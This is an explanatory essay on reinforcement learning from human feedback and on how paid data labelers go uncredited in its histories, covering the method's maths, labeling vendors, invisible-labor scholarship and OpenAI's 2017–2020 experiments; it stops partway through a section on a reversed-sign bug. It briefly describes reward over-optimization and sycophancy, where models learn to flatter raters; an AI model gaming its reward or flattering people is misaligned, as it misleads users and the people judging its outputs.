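# Data labelers and contractors in the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback

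## How RLHF uses human labor, and how workers drop out of histories of science

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when a goal is hard to write down as a rule but easy to recognize in an example. Most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, for instance, though nobody has a formula for helpfulness. Lambert (2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, in his textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The best-known published instance is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from earlier that year.

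Most of the judgments come from labelers, people a company pays to write, compare, rate or classify text. Histories of the method usually focus on papers, researchers and companies. In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Williams and Miceli (2023) charge more broadly that technology companies outsource and hide the human work behind AI. Whether this charge holds for RLHF depends on where the labelers' work enters the model and on what it means for a worker to be missing from a record.

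### The three steps

Before RLHF starts, a developer trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues the text it is given, so it doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage, completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a plant-breeding treaty. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through later stages of training, gave only the name and the dates of office.

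The first step uses demonstrations. A labeler reads a prompt and writes a good answer, and the developer trains the model to give higher probability to the labeler's words, token by token. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning. It teaches the model the question-and-answer format and a good deal about what an answer looks like.

In the second step, the fine-tuned model produces two or more answers to the same prompt and a labeler picks the better one. In another of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer bluntly tells the user to practice, sleep, and stop overthinking it. The other opens with sympathy and suggests a single practice run. Neither contains an error, so the labeler is judging tone. A collection of such comparisons is called preference data.

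The developer uses the preference data to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model whose last layer now puts out a single number instead of a word. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives to answer y on prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, turns a difference in scores into a probability: the chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then lowers, over all the comparisons, the loss

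−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is small when the labeler's choice already had much the higher score, and large when it had the lower one.

Suppose the reward model scores the sympathetic answer 2 and the blunt answer 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model in effect predicts that labelers will choose the sympathetic answer 73 percent of the time. If the labeler chooses it, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler chooses the blunt answer, the gap enters the formula as −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31. Training widens the gap in the first case and narrows it in the second, where the push is about 2.7 times as strong because the slope of the loss is 0.73 rather than 0.27. The prompt, answers and model are the same in both cases, so the labeler's choice alone determines the direction of the update.

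Real training averages over many comparisons, and labelers disagree. If seven labelers in ten prefer the sympathetic answer, the loss on that pair is lowest at a reward gap of log(7/3), about 0.85. The three who preferred the blunt answer affect the result only by making the gap smaller, and the formula doesn't record who chose which answer or why. Labelers may also rank several answers at once, which collects the same data more efficiently, since a ranking of four answers yields six pairs.

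The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No labeler reads these answers as they are produced, although a developer can send some of them out for another round of comparisons. Training usually aims to maximize the reward minus a penalty, r(x, y) − β·KL, where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the fine-tuned model of the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates the labelers' preferences. Without some restraint, a policy can learn to produce answers that score very well but that no labeler would have picked, a failure known as over-optimization. Because the penalty keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned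 model, the demonstrations that shaped that model continue to influence the policy until training ends.

RLHF is now only one part of this later training, which developers call post-training. Lambert divides post-training into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, as in much of mathematics. RLHF dominates preference fine-tuning, which deals with style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

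### What labelers supply, and to which model

"Human feedback" is a loose name for several kinds of work, and they do not all feed the same model.

| Input | What the labeler does | Which model it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Writes a question or instruction (users of a product can also supply these) | None alone; prompts are the starting text in all three steps |
| Demonstrations | Writes an example answer | The fine-tuned language model |
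| Comparisons | Picks the better of two answers, or ranks several | The reward model, and through it the final policy |
| Safety labels | Marks a text as violent, sexually abusive or otherwise harmful | A toxicity classifier |

Writers most easily confuse the last row with the others. A toxicity classifier detects harmful text in training data or in a chatbot's answers. It is not a reward model, and developers can build a toxicity classifier without doing RLHF. Williams and Miceli call the work of contractors in the United States on ChatGPT similar to that of workers in Kenya who sorted "toxic" material for the same client. The similarity may be close enough for an argument about pay, but it is not close enough for a history of RLHF, because a person who ranked answers and a person who marked descriptions of torture contributed to different models, even if both models ended up in one product.

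Williams and Miceli also count as labor the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT's users give for free. These ratings are literally human feedback, but the people who give them are customers, and there is little reason to ask who recorded their names.

### From developer to labeler

Developers mostly buy these inputs from intermediaries. They either hire a vendor, a company that recruits and manages labelers, or post tasks on a freelance platform, where individuals are paid per task. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, an undated explainer that covers events up to 2024, gives examples of both. OpenAI contracted with the vendor Scale AI, and Microsoft with Surge AI. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a general marketplace where clients can post tasks as varied as translation and photo labeling. The labelers range from general workers in countries such as Kenya, India, the Philippines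 and Venezuela to doctors and lawyers who label material in their own fields.

There can be more than one company between a developer and its labelers. Scale AI recruited labelers through a subsidiary, Remotasks, and neither company's website mentioned the other. Privacy International's account draws on a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found labelers in Kenya who did not know that Remotasks belonged to Scale AI or which developer had ordered the work. Some did not know what the labels were for. Projects had code names such as "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst", and workers were warned not to reveal much about what they did.

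Privacy International, which campaigns on these issues, interprets the secrecy as deliberate concealment, but commercial clients also have ordinary reasons to keep projects confidential. Several of the tasks, such as picking out clothes or pedestrians in images, had nothing to do with language models. Whatever the motive, secrecy affects the historical record, because a labeler who never learned the client's name cannot later say which model they worked on, and a developer who dealt only with a vendor may have no list of workers to credit.

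### Invisible labor

Workers also go unrecorded when nobody is keeping a secret and their colleagues know them by name. Historians and sociologists of science were studying such cases well before language models existed. They call this invisible labor, or invisible work, which here means work that a result depends on but that published accounts of the result do not describe or credit.

Shapin's *The Invisible Technician* (1989) is a founding text on the people who carried out experiments and looked after instruments while someone else put their name to the findings. In an earlier article on the laboratory of the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle, Shapin wrote that such assistants "made the machines work, but they could not make knowledge." A later survey of the field, *Invisible Technicians, Instrument-makers and Artisans* (2016), restates the point but adds that historians failed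 to include these people more than they removed them. It also repeats Shapin's observation that when masters mentioned their technicians, it was usually to explain a mistake or an accident. Readers of machine-learning papers can look for the same habit by checking whether labelers appear as contributors or only as a source of noise in the data.

Star and Strauss (1999), sociologists writing for designers of workplace software, cite Shapin's article in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* but start from a different premise, that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible." People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and what counts as an indicator is negotiable. In domestic service, one of their cases, an employer can see the clean room and treat the cleaner as a "non-person". The podcast Talking About Organizations sorts the article's cases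 into those where only the product is visible, those where only the worker is visible, and those where neither is. Labeling can fall under any of these. Chatbot users read answers shaped by labelers' choices without seeing the labelers, while readers of a technical paper may learn how many labelers there were but not what they decided.

*When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) gives the fullest historical case. During the Second World War, the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory employed nearly two hundred women as "computers", who calculated the paths of shells by hand and with desk machines. In 1945 it picked six of them to program ENIAC, the first American electronic computer: Kathleen McNulty, Frances Bilas, Betty Jean Jennings, Ruth Lichterman, Elizabeth Snyder and Marlyn Wescoff. They had no manual and worked from wiring diagrams. According to Jennings, they learned to diagnose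 faults almost down to the individual vacuum tube, as well as the engineers could or better. The laboratory had rated this kind of computing work as subprofessional, and the project treated programming as a clerical job.

War Department press releases in February 1946 named three men as primarily responsible for the technical work. The New York Times reported that ENIAC had solved in 15 seconds a problem that would have taken a trained man weeks, but left out the time the women had spent setting it up. Official accounts did not mention that Snyder and Jennings had developed the trajectory program for the public demonstration. When the Army used a well-known press photograph in a recruitment advertisement, it cropped the women out. Light finds the cropping understandable, since the operators were civilians, and grants that a few newspaper articles mentioned the women, though only as an unnamed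 group. Her argument rests on the omissions taken together. Later historians took the job's low grade as a sign that it had involved nothing inventive, and so saw no reason to study it.

The ENIAC comparison applies only partly to labelers. The ENIAC operators were six people with rare knowledge of one machine, whereas a labeling project can spread small, similar tasks over a large and changing workforce. Light's article also does not imply that every overlooked job required as much skill as theirs. But in both cases, an employer's grading of a job is poor evidence of what the job required, and the only way to learn that is to find out what the workers did.

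*Mechanisms of Invisibility* (2017), an article in a sociology journal, identifies cultural, legal and spatial mechanisms that make work drop from view. Labeling likely offers examples of the legal and spatial kinds. Platform workers often have no formal employer, and many live on a different continent from the developer.

### Four places where a name can appear

Williams and Miceli take from the researcher Noopur Raval the question of how and for whom such work is invisible. The question is useful because "invisible" alone is too broad to test. A labeler's work is visible to the labeler and to the vendor who pays for it. In published accounts of a technique, a contributor can appear in four places, and someone who appears in one may not appear in another.

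Authorship is the strongest of these. It puts a person's name on the paper and credits them with a share of the ideas and the text. But someone can contribute a great deal without being named as an author. Herman Goldstine, the Army's liaison on ENIAC, recalled that his wife Adele had contributed heavily to a 1947 paper on programming that appeared under his name and John von Neumann's.

An acknowledgment thanks people, by name or as a group, without crediting them with ideas. Light describes a similar practice in particle physics, where laboratories hired women to search photographs for particle tracks. Until the 1950s, each published photograph carried the name of the woman who had scanned it. By the time publications came out under the name of the laboratory's head instead, the work had lost status, though it had not changed much.

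A methods section can make labelers' work visible without naming them, by reporting how many there were, how the researchers selected them, what instructions they followed and how often they agreed. Workers can also be named without much account of their knowledge. Captions for a set of ENIAC photographs gave the operators' full names but described them as "setting program switches" and "standing at function tables", which gives little idea of what they knew.

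People who were not involved in the original work decide whether to mention its workers in later textbooks, surveys, encyclopedias and journalism. They tend to rely on the original papers and press releases. Half a century after ENIAC's unveiling, the leading journal in the history of computing published an anniversary issue on the machine that barely mentioned its programmers, and other histories printed the programmers' photographs without their names.

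Separating these turns a general complaint into specific claims that a reader can check. It does not settle how much credit labelers deserve, because that depends on what one thinks building a technique involves. It also shows where a missing name might still be found. For example, the ENIAC photographs with full captions were never published because Goldstine judged many of the photographs too poor, but he kept the captions, and Light found the women's names in his papers.

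## Whom the standard histories of RLHF credit

People are more likely to learn the history of RLHF from a textbook, a survey, an encyclopedia article or the official biography of a well-known researcher than from the original papers. In each of these, a reader can check whom the writers credit, what they call the people who gave the feedback, and whether they mention a vendor or a paid workforce.

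### Papers in one chapter, purchasing in another

"A Tiny History of RLHF", the second chapter of Lambert's textbook in its September 2026 version, covers three periods in about two pages. The first opens with TAMER, a method that trained a model on people's scores of a software agent's actions. The period's high point is a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of agents playing Atari video games. The second period begins with a 2019 paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, where much of the field's vocabulary took its present form, and continues with applications from summarizing text to InstructGPT. The third starts with ChatGPT and lists later models whose developers used RLHF.

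Lambert calls the people who gave the feedback "humans" throughout the chapter and mentions no labeler, contractor or vendor. But Christiano is also the only researcher he names in the prose, which otherwise refers to work by title, project or company. Other researchers get credit through the numbered references, each of which leads to a list of authors. People who only ranked answers aren't on those lists, so a history built on citations leaves them out without anyone having decided to.

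The chapter comes closest to discussing the labelers when Lambert quotes OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT. OpenAI said that it had used InstructGPT's methods "but with slight differences in the data collection setup," which is the part of the process where labelers work. Lambert then moves on to later models without asking what the differences were or who collected the data.

Lambert's introductory chapter has a second, more personal history of the years since ChatGPT. He writes that many companies doubted they needed RLHF, and that the doubt lasted especially among groups that released their models openly and could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. The companies that embraced the method early, he writes, "ended up winning out." The open groups' first big shift came with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the language model on comparisons without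 a separate reward model. DPO took off only after developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. Lambert can credit colleagues for contributions as specific as this one, and he recalls that Chris Manning, one of DPO's inventors, thanked him for "saving DPO."

Lambert first discusses the workforce in chapter 11, *Preference Data*. He calls preference data the engine of RLHF and describes collecting it well as one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he writes, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

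Comparisons are most useful when labelers judge answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer can't reuse one large dataset indefinitely and has to keep buying labor as training proceeds. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting six weeks, with the vendor delivering a batch each week. His example is a smaller contract, worth about $500,000. The first weeks go to calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model. Sometimes it isn't, and a team new to the process may spend the last weeks paying for comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of purchased data was never used to train a final model.

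Lambert built an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT's release, and he describes data vendors from a buyer's perspective. Vendors favor customers with large budgets or famous names, and they often discount the first batches to keep a training team buying. Some delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Others advertised clients they had never worked for. He compares the way companies such as Scale AI manage their workforces to the way AI labs manage large jobs on their computing clusters, so customers have to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead.

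A labeler's account of the same six weeks might cover the pay, the hours and the answers that were hard to judge. Lambert briefly describes the labeling instructions as intricate documents that buyer and vendor agree on, but does not mention the people who have to apply them. The discarded batches also make credit harder to assign. Someone hired for the first week may have produced nothing that a model learned from. Yet the developer narrows down what it wants during those early weeks, so the rejected work may still have shaped the task for later labelers.

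In the chapter, Lambert discusses labelers in more detail as a source of error. Lambert warns of prefix bias, where the opening of an answer sways the labeler's choice, and of sycophancy, where a model learns to flatter because people reward flattery. This somewhat resembles Shapin's observation that seventeenth-century masters mentioned their technicians mostly to explain a mistake. But Lambert has a practical reason to focus on labelers' errors, since a model trained on biased comparisons picks up the bias.

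Toward the end of the chapter, Lambert notes that professional workforces now generate the data for the most popular language models. He writes that this raises questions about "who is creating the data and how the context of their workplace informs it," but he does not answer them.

### A history that begins in 1662

That passage has hardly changed since it appeared in Lambert, Gilbert and Zick's *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023). The article itself gives a different kind of history, starting with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, a French textbook that taught readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. It then moves to Jeremy Bentham, who held that everything in life could be weighed, and to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem of 1947, which states conditions under which a person's choices among risky options can be treated as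 maximizing the expected value of a single number, called utility.

A second line runs from psychologists' experiments on reward to the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose work in the 1950s gave reinforcement learning its central equation. In its simplest form the equation is

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ·V(s′)]

The value V of a situation s is the reward r for the best available action a, plus the value of the situation s′ that follows, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The equation takes the reward as given, which is reasonable in a control problem such as keeping a machine's energy use low. RLHF replaces r with a model of people's preferences, which shift over time and differ between people. Lambert and colleagues argue that the field inherited its mathematics from problems with a clear notion of success and kept their premises without examining them. One such premise is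 that a single model can represent many people's preferences by adding them together. Economists disagree about whether that is possible, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy every reasonable fairness condition at once.

Labelers are absent from the first three centuries of this history, when the job did not exist, but they appear when it reaches language models. In their introduction, Lambert and colleagues say that developers train reward models on comparisons from "many crowdworkers", and they later note that these workers generally receive detailed instructions about which styles or values to prioritize. They also ask whether repetitive labeling changes a person's preferences, whether professional crowdworkers follow their instructions or their own values, and how few people can represent a population.

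In their list of the field's premises, Lambert and colleagues attribute the preferences to "users", although the comparisons come largely from paid workers following a client's instructions. Elsewhere in the same article, they ask whether such comparisons carry over to users.

Most of these questions are about labelers as a sample. Who the labelers are and how often they disagree matter if the worry is whose values end up in the model. Credit is a separate issue, because how representative a group of labelers is doesn't determine whether they did good work or were thanked for it.

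### Contractors, teachers and oracles

Wikipedia's volunteer editors also mention the labor in the technical parts of their article on RLHF but leave it out of the history. The historical passages credit OpenAI with introducing the algorithm in its present form and popularizing it with InstructGPT, and credit OpenAI and DeepMind with training the Atari agents, for which "a human" chose between two clips. The running text credits only two researchers by name with a result, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong, for a 2026 refinement of DPO. In the step-by-step description of training, however, "human annotators" supply the rankings, and "human contractors" usually write both the prompts and the answers for fine-tuning. The discussion of the method's limitations describes annotators as expensive, inconsistent and possibly biased. The article does not state who hires the contractors or where they work.

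Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the most careful technical history of the group. They trace the modern method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two teams introduced independently in 2011. The name RLHF came about a decade later. In a 2017 paper that researchers now often cite as a founding text of RLHF, Christiano and colleagues used the older term for their work. The survey's account covers only methods, papers and their authors.

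Paid labelers appear about twenty-five pages later, in a section on collecting labels, with the word "paid" in parentheses. Kaufmann and colleagues write there that in early work on language models, the labelers' choices often differed from the researchers'. A later team responded by training the labelers, keeping a channel open for their questions and giving them feedback. Unlike the other histories, which don't explain how the feedback was produced, this one shows that researchers and labelers have to work out together what a good answer is.

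Most of the survey, though, refers to the labeler as a "teacher" or an "oracle", and sometimes represents the labeler as a number. Some researchers account for differences in reliability by adding a rationality coefficient, β, so that the chance a labeler prefers A to B is σ(β·(r(A) − r(B))). When A scores one point higher, a labeler with β = 1 chooses it about 73 percent of the time and a labeler with β = 3 about 95 percent. A labeler with β = 0 chooses at random. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that a person's β may change during the work because of fatigue or the order of the questions.

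Errors can even be useful. Labelers make more of them when two answers are close in quality, so the error rate indicates the size of the gap. The choices of a perfectly reliable labeler would show only which answer is better. But the basic formula assumes that all labelers want the same thing and differ only in how accurately they report it, so a labeler who disagrees with the rest for a good reason gets a low β and counts as unreliable. Kaufmann and colleagues point to newer work that drops this assumption.

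### Inventors and co-inventors

Official biographies name individuals much more freely. The World Economic Forum's profile page, *Dario Amodei*, states that the chief executive of Anthropic "co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback." Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, calls him "the co-inventor of the reinforcement learning from human feedback technique" in its profile, also titled *Dario Amodei*. Neither passage names another inventor.

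NIST (2024), the US government's standards institute, credits Christiano on its staff page with having "pioneered work on reinforcement learning from human feedback" at OpenAI. The U.S. Department of Commerce, which NIST belongs to, used the same sentence when it announced his appointment to a government AI safety post. Reporting on the appointment, CDO Magazine added that Christiano "is considered one of the principal architects of RLHF", without saying who considers him one. The OpenAI Foundation made a more modest claim when he joined its board in September 2026, crediting him with having "contributed foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback." Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) has nearly the same phrase.

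A third researcher, Jan Leike, "prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback" while at DeepMind, according to his profile by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

These notices don't contradict one another, but several share wording, so they represent fewer independent judgments than their number suggests. Christiano, Leike and Amodei wrote the 2017 paper with Tom Brown, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg. "Pioneered" and "foundational" fit the technical histories, according to which the paper showed the approach working in video games and simulated control tasks. "Invented", the strongest verb, appears where readers are least likely to have a technical history at hand. It is harder to defend, because TAMER dates from 2009 and two other teams were already training agents on people's preferences by 2011.

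### Does the charge of omission hold?

| Text | Whom it credits | Its words for the people giving feedback | Vendor or workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, chapter 2 | Papers, projects and companies; Christiano is the one researcher named in the prose | "Humans" | Neither |
| Lambert, chapter 11 | Technical papers (the chapter is a guide, not a history) | "Labelers", "annotators", "professional workforces" | Both, mainly under sourcing and contracts; Scale AI by name |
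| Lambert and colleagues | Philosophers, economists, psychologists and control theorists, then technical papers | "Crowdworkers", "workers", "data-workers", "users" | A workforce, in the introduction and the passages on data |
| Online encyclopedia article | Mainly OpenAI and DeepMind | "Annotators", "contractors", "a human" | Contractors, in the steps of training; no vendor |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Authors of technical papers | "Labelers", "teachers", "oracle" | Paid labelers, in the section on collecting labels |
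| Biographies and press notices | Amodei, Christiano or Leike | None in the sentences on RLHF | Neither in those sentences |

Some of these writers say they aren't trying to be complete. Lambert calls his history a starting point and refers readers who want more to a proper survey, and Lambert and colleagues write that their historical section is not meant as a survey. A two-page history of ideas has to leave out most things. Chapter 2 omits computer chips and the engineers who kept the training runs going, as well as labelers. It would also be unreasonable to expect a chief executive's profile to list the people who ranked answers.

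This is a good defense of a list with gaps, but a weaker defense of an explanation with gaps. Lambert offers an explanation when he writes that the papers in his chapter show why many parts of the RLHF pipeline are what they are. The comparison with chips doesn't help much, because all of deep learning needs chips, whereas human judgments distinguish RLHF from other reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues even limit their survey to methods in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the goal.

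Lambert's own book contains the best evidence that labor belongs in the explanation. Chapter 1 links lasting doubt about RLHF to being unable to afford the data. According to chapter 11, many teams that adopt RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback (comparisons made by a model) or ready-made reward models, because collecting comparisons from people is so expensive and difficult. If that is right, the price of labelers' time affected who used the method and which substitutes they chose. Someone who read only chapter 2 would have no reason to suspect this, because that chapter presents a series of ideas, each building on the one before.

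This argument is limited because a high cost doesn't establish credit, as electricity is expensive too. To count labelers as contributors, a historian would need evidence that their knowledge or decisions changed the result. These texts contain almost none, apart from the survey's few paragraphs on agreement. Such evidence was available, since several of the OpenAI papers they cite describe the contractors who did the work.

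The charge fits "A Tiny History of RLHF" and the historical passages of the encyclopedia article, which explain how the method arose but omit the people whose judgments it depends on. It fits the survey's account of origins less well, because the survey later discusses the labelers and the difficulty of managing them. The biographies deserve a narrower criticism for using the word "invented", and researchers from 2009 and 2011 have at least as much reason to object to that word as labelers do.

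The charge does not fit the 2023 article, which raises the question of who the labelers are, or Lambert's book as a whole, which contains more about the market for their work than any of the other texts. But the book's arrangement is open to objection, because labelers appear in the chapter on how to buy data and not in the one on how RLHF came about. This makes them seem relevant only to procurement and not to the history.

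The question Lambert leaves open has also been partly answered since 2023. Reporters and researchers have interviewed labelers in Kenya and elsewhere, so more is known about who creates the data. It is much harder to find out how a labeler's workplace affects their choices, because that would mean matching individual comparisons to the conditions under which people made them, and the companies that hold such records rarely publish them.

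## OpenAI's experiments of 2017 to 2020

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI researchers published three papers that histories of RLHF regularly cite. The 2017 paper is about games and simulated robots, and the 2019 and 2020 papers are about language models. The researchers describe their labelers in far more detail than the histories do. Over those three years, they also changed their minds about how closely they needed to work with the labelers.

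### Who compared the clips in 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play seven Atari games and control eight simulated robots without access to the score. From time to time, a person watched two one- to two-second clips of an agent's behavior and picked the better one, called them a tie, or answered "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" pairs and fitted a reward model to the remaining answers, which replaced the score. Human trainers had already taught agents through a learned reward function in TAMER (2009), but in much simpler settings, and Christiano and colleagues claim only the increase in scale as their contribution.

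Contractors labeled all seven games and six of the robot tasks. An author labeled the other two robot tasks, Reacher (a robot arm) and Cheetah (a running robot), because time was short. Each robot task took 700 comparisons and each game 5,500, so contractors made about 42,700 comparisons in the main experiments and the author made 1,400. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and between half an hour and five hours per task. In total, their labeling took about 40 hours at most.

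The researchers published the instructions in full. Contractors signed up for a slot in a spreadsheet, opened a web page and chose the clip "in which better things happen", based only on what the clips showed. A sentence or two explained what counted as better in each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for the robot's center to move to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. Contractors on the Atari tasks first had to play the game themselves for five minutes, because a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about. If the server ran out of clips for more than a couple of minutes, contractors could message "@tom" on Slack, presumably co-author Tom Brown.

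Both the instructions and the way people applied them affected the results. For comparison, the researchers trained agents on simulated labelers that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On most of the robot tasks, human comparisons were between half as useful as the simulated ones and equally useful. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human comparisons were clearly more useful, apparently because the instructions put standing upright ahead of speed.

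In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the real score gives it little to learn from. The researchers instructed contractors to favor overtaking other cars, but in their comparisons the contractors tended to reward any progress toward overtaking one. The researchers don't seem to have asked for this, but it helped the agent trained on those comparisons do better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the real score.

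Human feedback worked less well in other tasks. The agent playing Qbert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers wanted labels to come quickly at first and then more slowly, but contractors worked at uneven rates. The learning curve for Hopper has an irregular stretch because one contractor did not follow the usual schedule.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for plain mistakes, by assuming that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. If R(A) is the reward model's total for clip A, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A to B becomes

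0.9·σ(R(A) − R(B)) + 0.05

The prediction stays between 5 and 95 percent however large the gap in reward, so a single mistake by a labeler can add at most −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss.

Christiano and colleagues state that they, not the contractors, supplied the feedback for the result that both organizations advertised, in which Hopper learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons made in under an hour. They say the same about two other new behaviors, although the contractors' instructions do cover one of these, a version of Enduro in which the car should stay level with the traffic. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), credits the backflip to "a human evaluator", and DeepMind's (2017) gives backflips as an example of what feedback from "a non-expert" can teach. Someone who read only the announcements would think an outsider had done work that a researcher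 did, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about invisible labor.

The price of labor was part of the argument for the method. Christiano and colleagues compared about $25 of computing with five hours of labeling, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They reasoned that because the two costs were already similar, reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little. The $36 is an illustration, and they don't state what the contractors earned. In the acknowledgments, they thank Tyler Adkisson, Mandy Beri, Jessica Richards, Heather Tran "and other contractors" for the data.

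### Labels on request, 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text. They trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, on four tasks: continuing book passages cheerfully, continuing them with vivid physical detail, summarizing news articles, and summarizing Reddit posts. Labelers chose the best of four outputs. About 5,000 choices were enough for each style task, while the main summarization models used 60,000 each.

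Contractors could message a researcher in 2017, but by 2019 OpenAI was sending work to labelers through a programming interface. Its software sent the vendor, Scale AI, a prompt with four outputs and received a number from 0 to 3 in return. The researchers explained each task with a few lines of instructions and 50 to 100 examples they had labeled themselves.

The labels also had to arrive while the model was training. The 2017 experiments had shown why this could matter. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned not to lose points without learning to score any, and the rallies went on forever. They concluded that feedback has to continue as the agent changes. Ziegler and colleagues therefore requested labels throughout training. If they collected N₀ labels beforehand and wanted N in total, the number due by episode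 n, out of 2 million, was

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)·(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Three quarters of the remaining labels were due by halfway through a run. If the labelers fell behind this schedule, training paused until they caught up. Scale typically returned answers in about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper.

Scale handled quality control. A few trusted labelers answered a set of test questions, and Scale mixed the questions they agreed on into the freelancers' work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. Turnaround was so short that Scale often identified poor labelers too late, when some of their answers could already be in the reward model. The published totals also understate the work, because they leave out the test questions and the labels Scale threw away. Ziegler and colleagues note that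 in a short run, this extra labor could easily exceed the labor behind the labels they used.

Labelers often disagreed with researchers when choosing among four outputs. Random guesses would match 25 percent of the time, and two researchers picked the same output about 60 percent of the time. For a researcher and a labeler, the main text gives 38 percent on sentiment and 46 percent on Reddit summaries, but the appendix gives 44 and 38 percent. The appendix lists 38 and 46 percent as the rates between pairs of labelers, so the main text probably repeats the wrong row. If so, labelers agreed with one another about Reddit summaries more often than they agreed with researchers. This could mean that the labelers shared a standard of their own, but the evidence is weak, and the 38 percent rate between researchers and labelers has a margin of error of 5 points.

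### The labelers' liking for copied text

Part of that standard seems to have been a preference for copied text. The main summarization models copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of the Reddit cases and 84 percent of the news cases. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences.

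Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why labelers favored copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and they had asked labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. They checked 30 summaries of each kind and judged 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on human-written summaries. The other explanation is that a labeler can check for copying very quickly, so some may have used it as a shortcut. The paper presents this only as a possibility, but OpenAI's blog post states that labelers "want to work as quickly as possible" and can do so by selecting whatever copies. Neither cites interviews with labelers or timings of their work.

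The printed instructions support the first explanation. They describe a good Reddit summary as one that is useful, accurately states the important points and makes sense on its own. The only fault they list is information that doesn't appear in the text, and a copied sentence can't have that fault. For news articles they add a second fault, quotations that don't appear word for word in the article, which copying also avoids. A labeler who chose the copied summary therefore broke no written rule. But the instructions do ask for more than accuracy, so OpenAI's statement that it had "only asked them to ensure accuracy" was not quite right.

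Some of the labelers' judgments also look better in hindsight. In 2019 the labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, but the researchers considered the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained their own labelers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and these labelers had the same preference. This time the researchers reviewed 143 of the judgments. In 20 of them the labeler had preferred the copied sentences by a wide margin, and the researchers found that the labelers' explanations made sense. Thirteen of those 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

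However, the 2020 labelers gave low ratings to summaries that simply copied text from Reddit posts. So by the researchers' standards, the 2019 labelers were probably right about some of the news summaries and wrong about many of the Reddit ones.

### The reversed sign

The labelers' instructions also determined the outcome of an accident. In the cheerful-continuation task, the model was supposed to maximize r − β·KL, the reward minus the penalty for straying from ordinary language. A code reorganization introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty in a way that still kept the model close to natural language. In effect, the model maximized −r − β·KL, so it was trained to write fluent English that earned the lowest possible reward.

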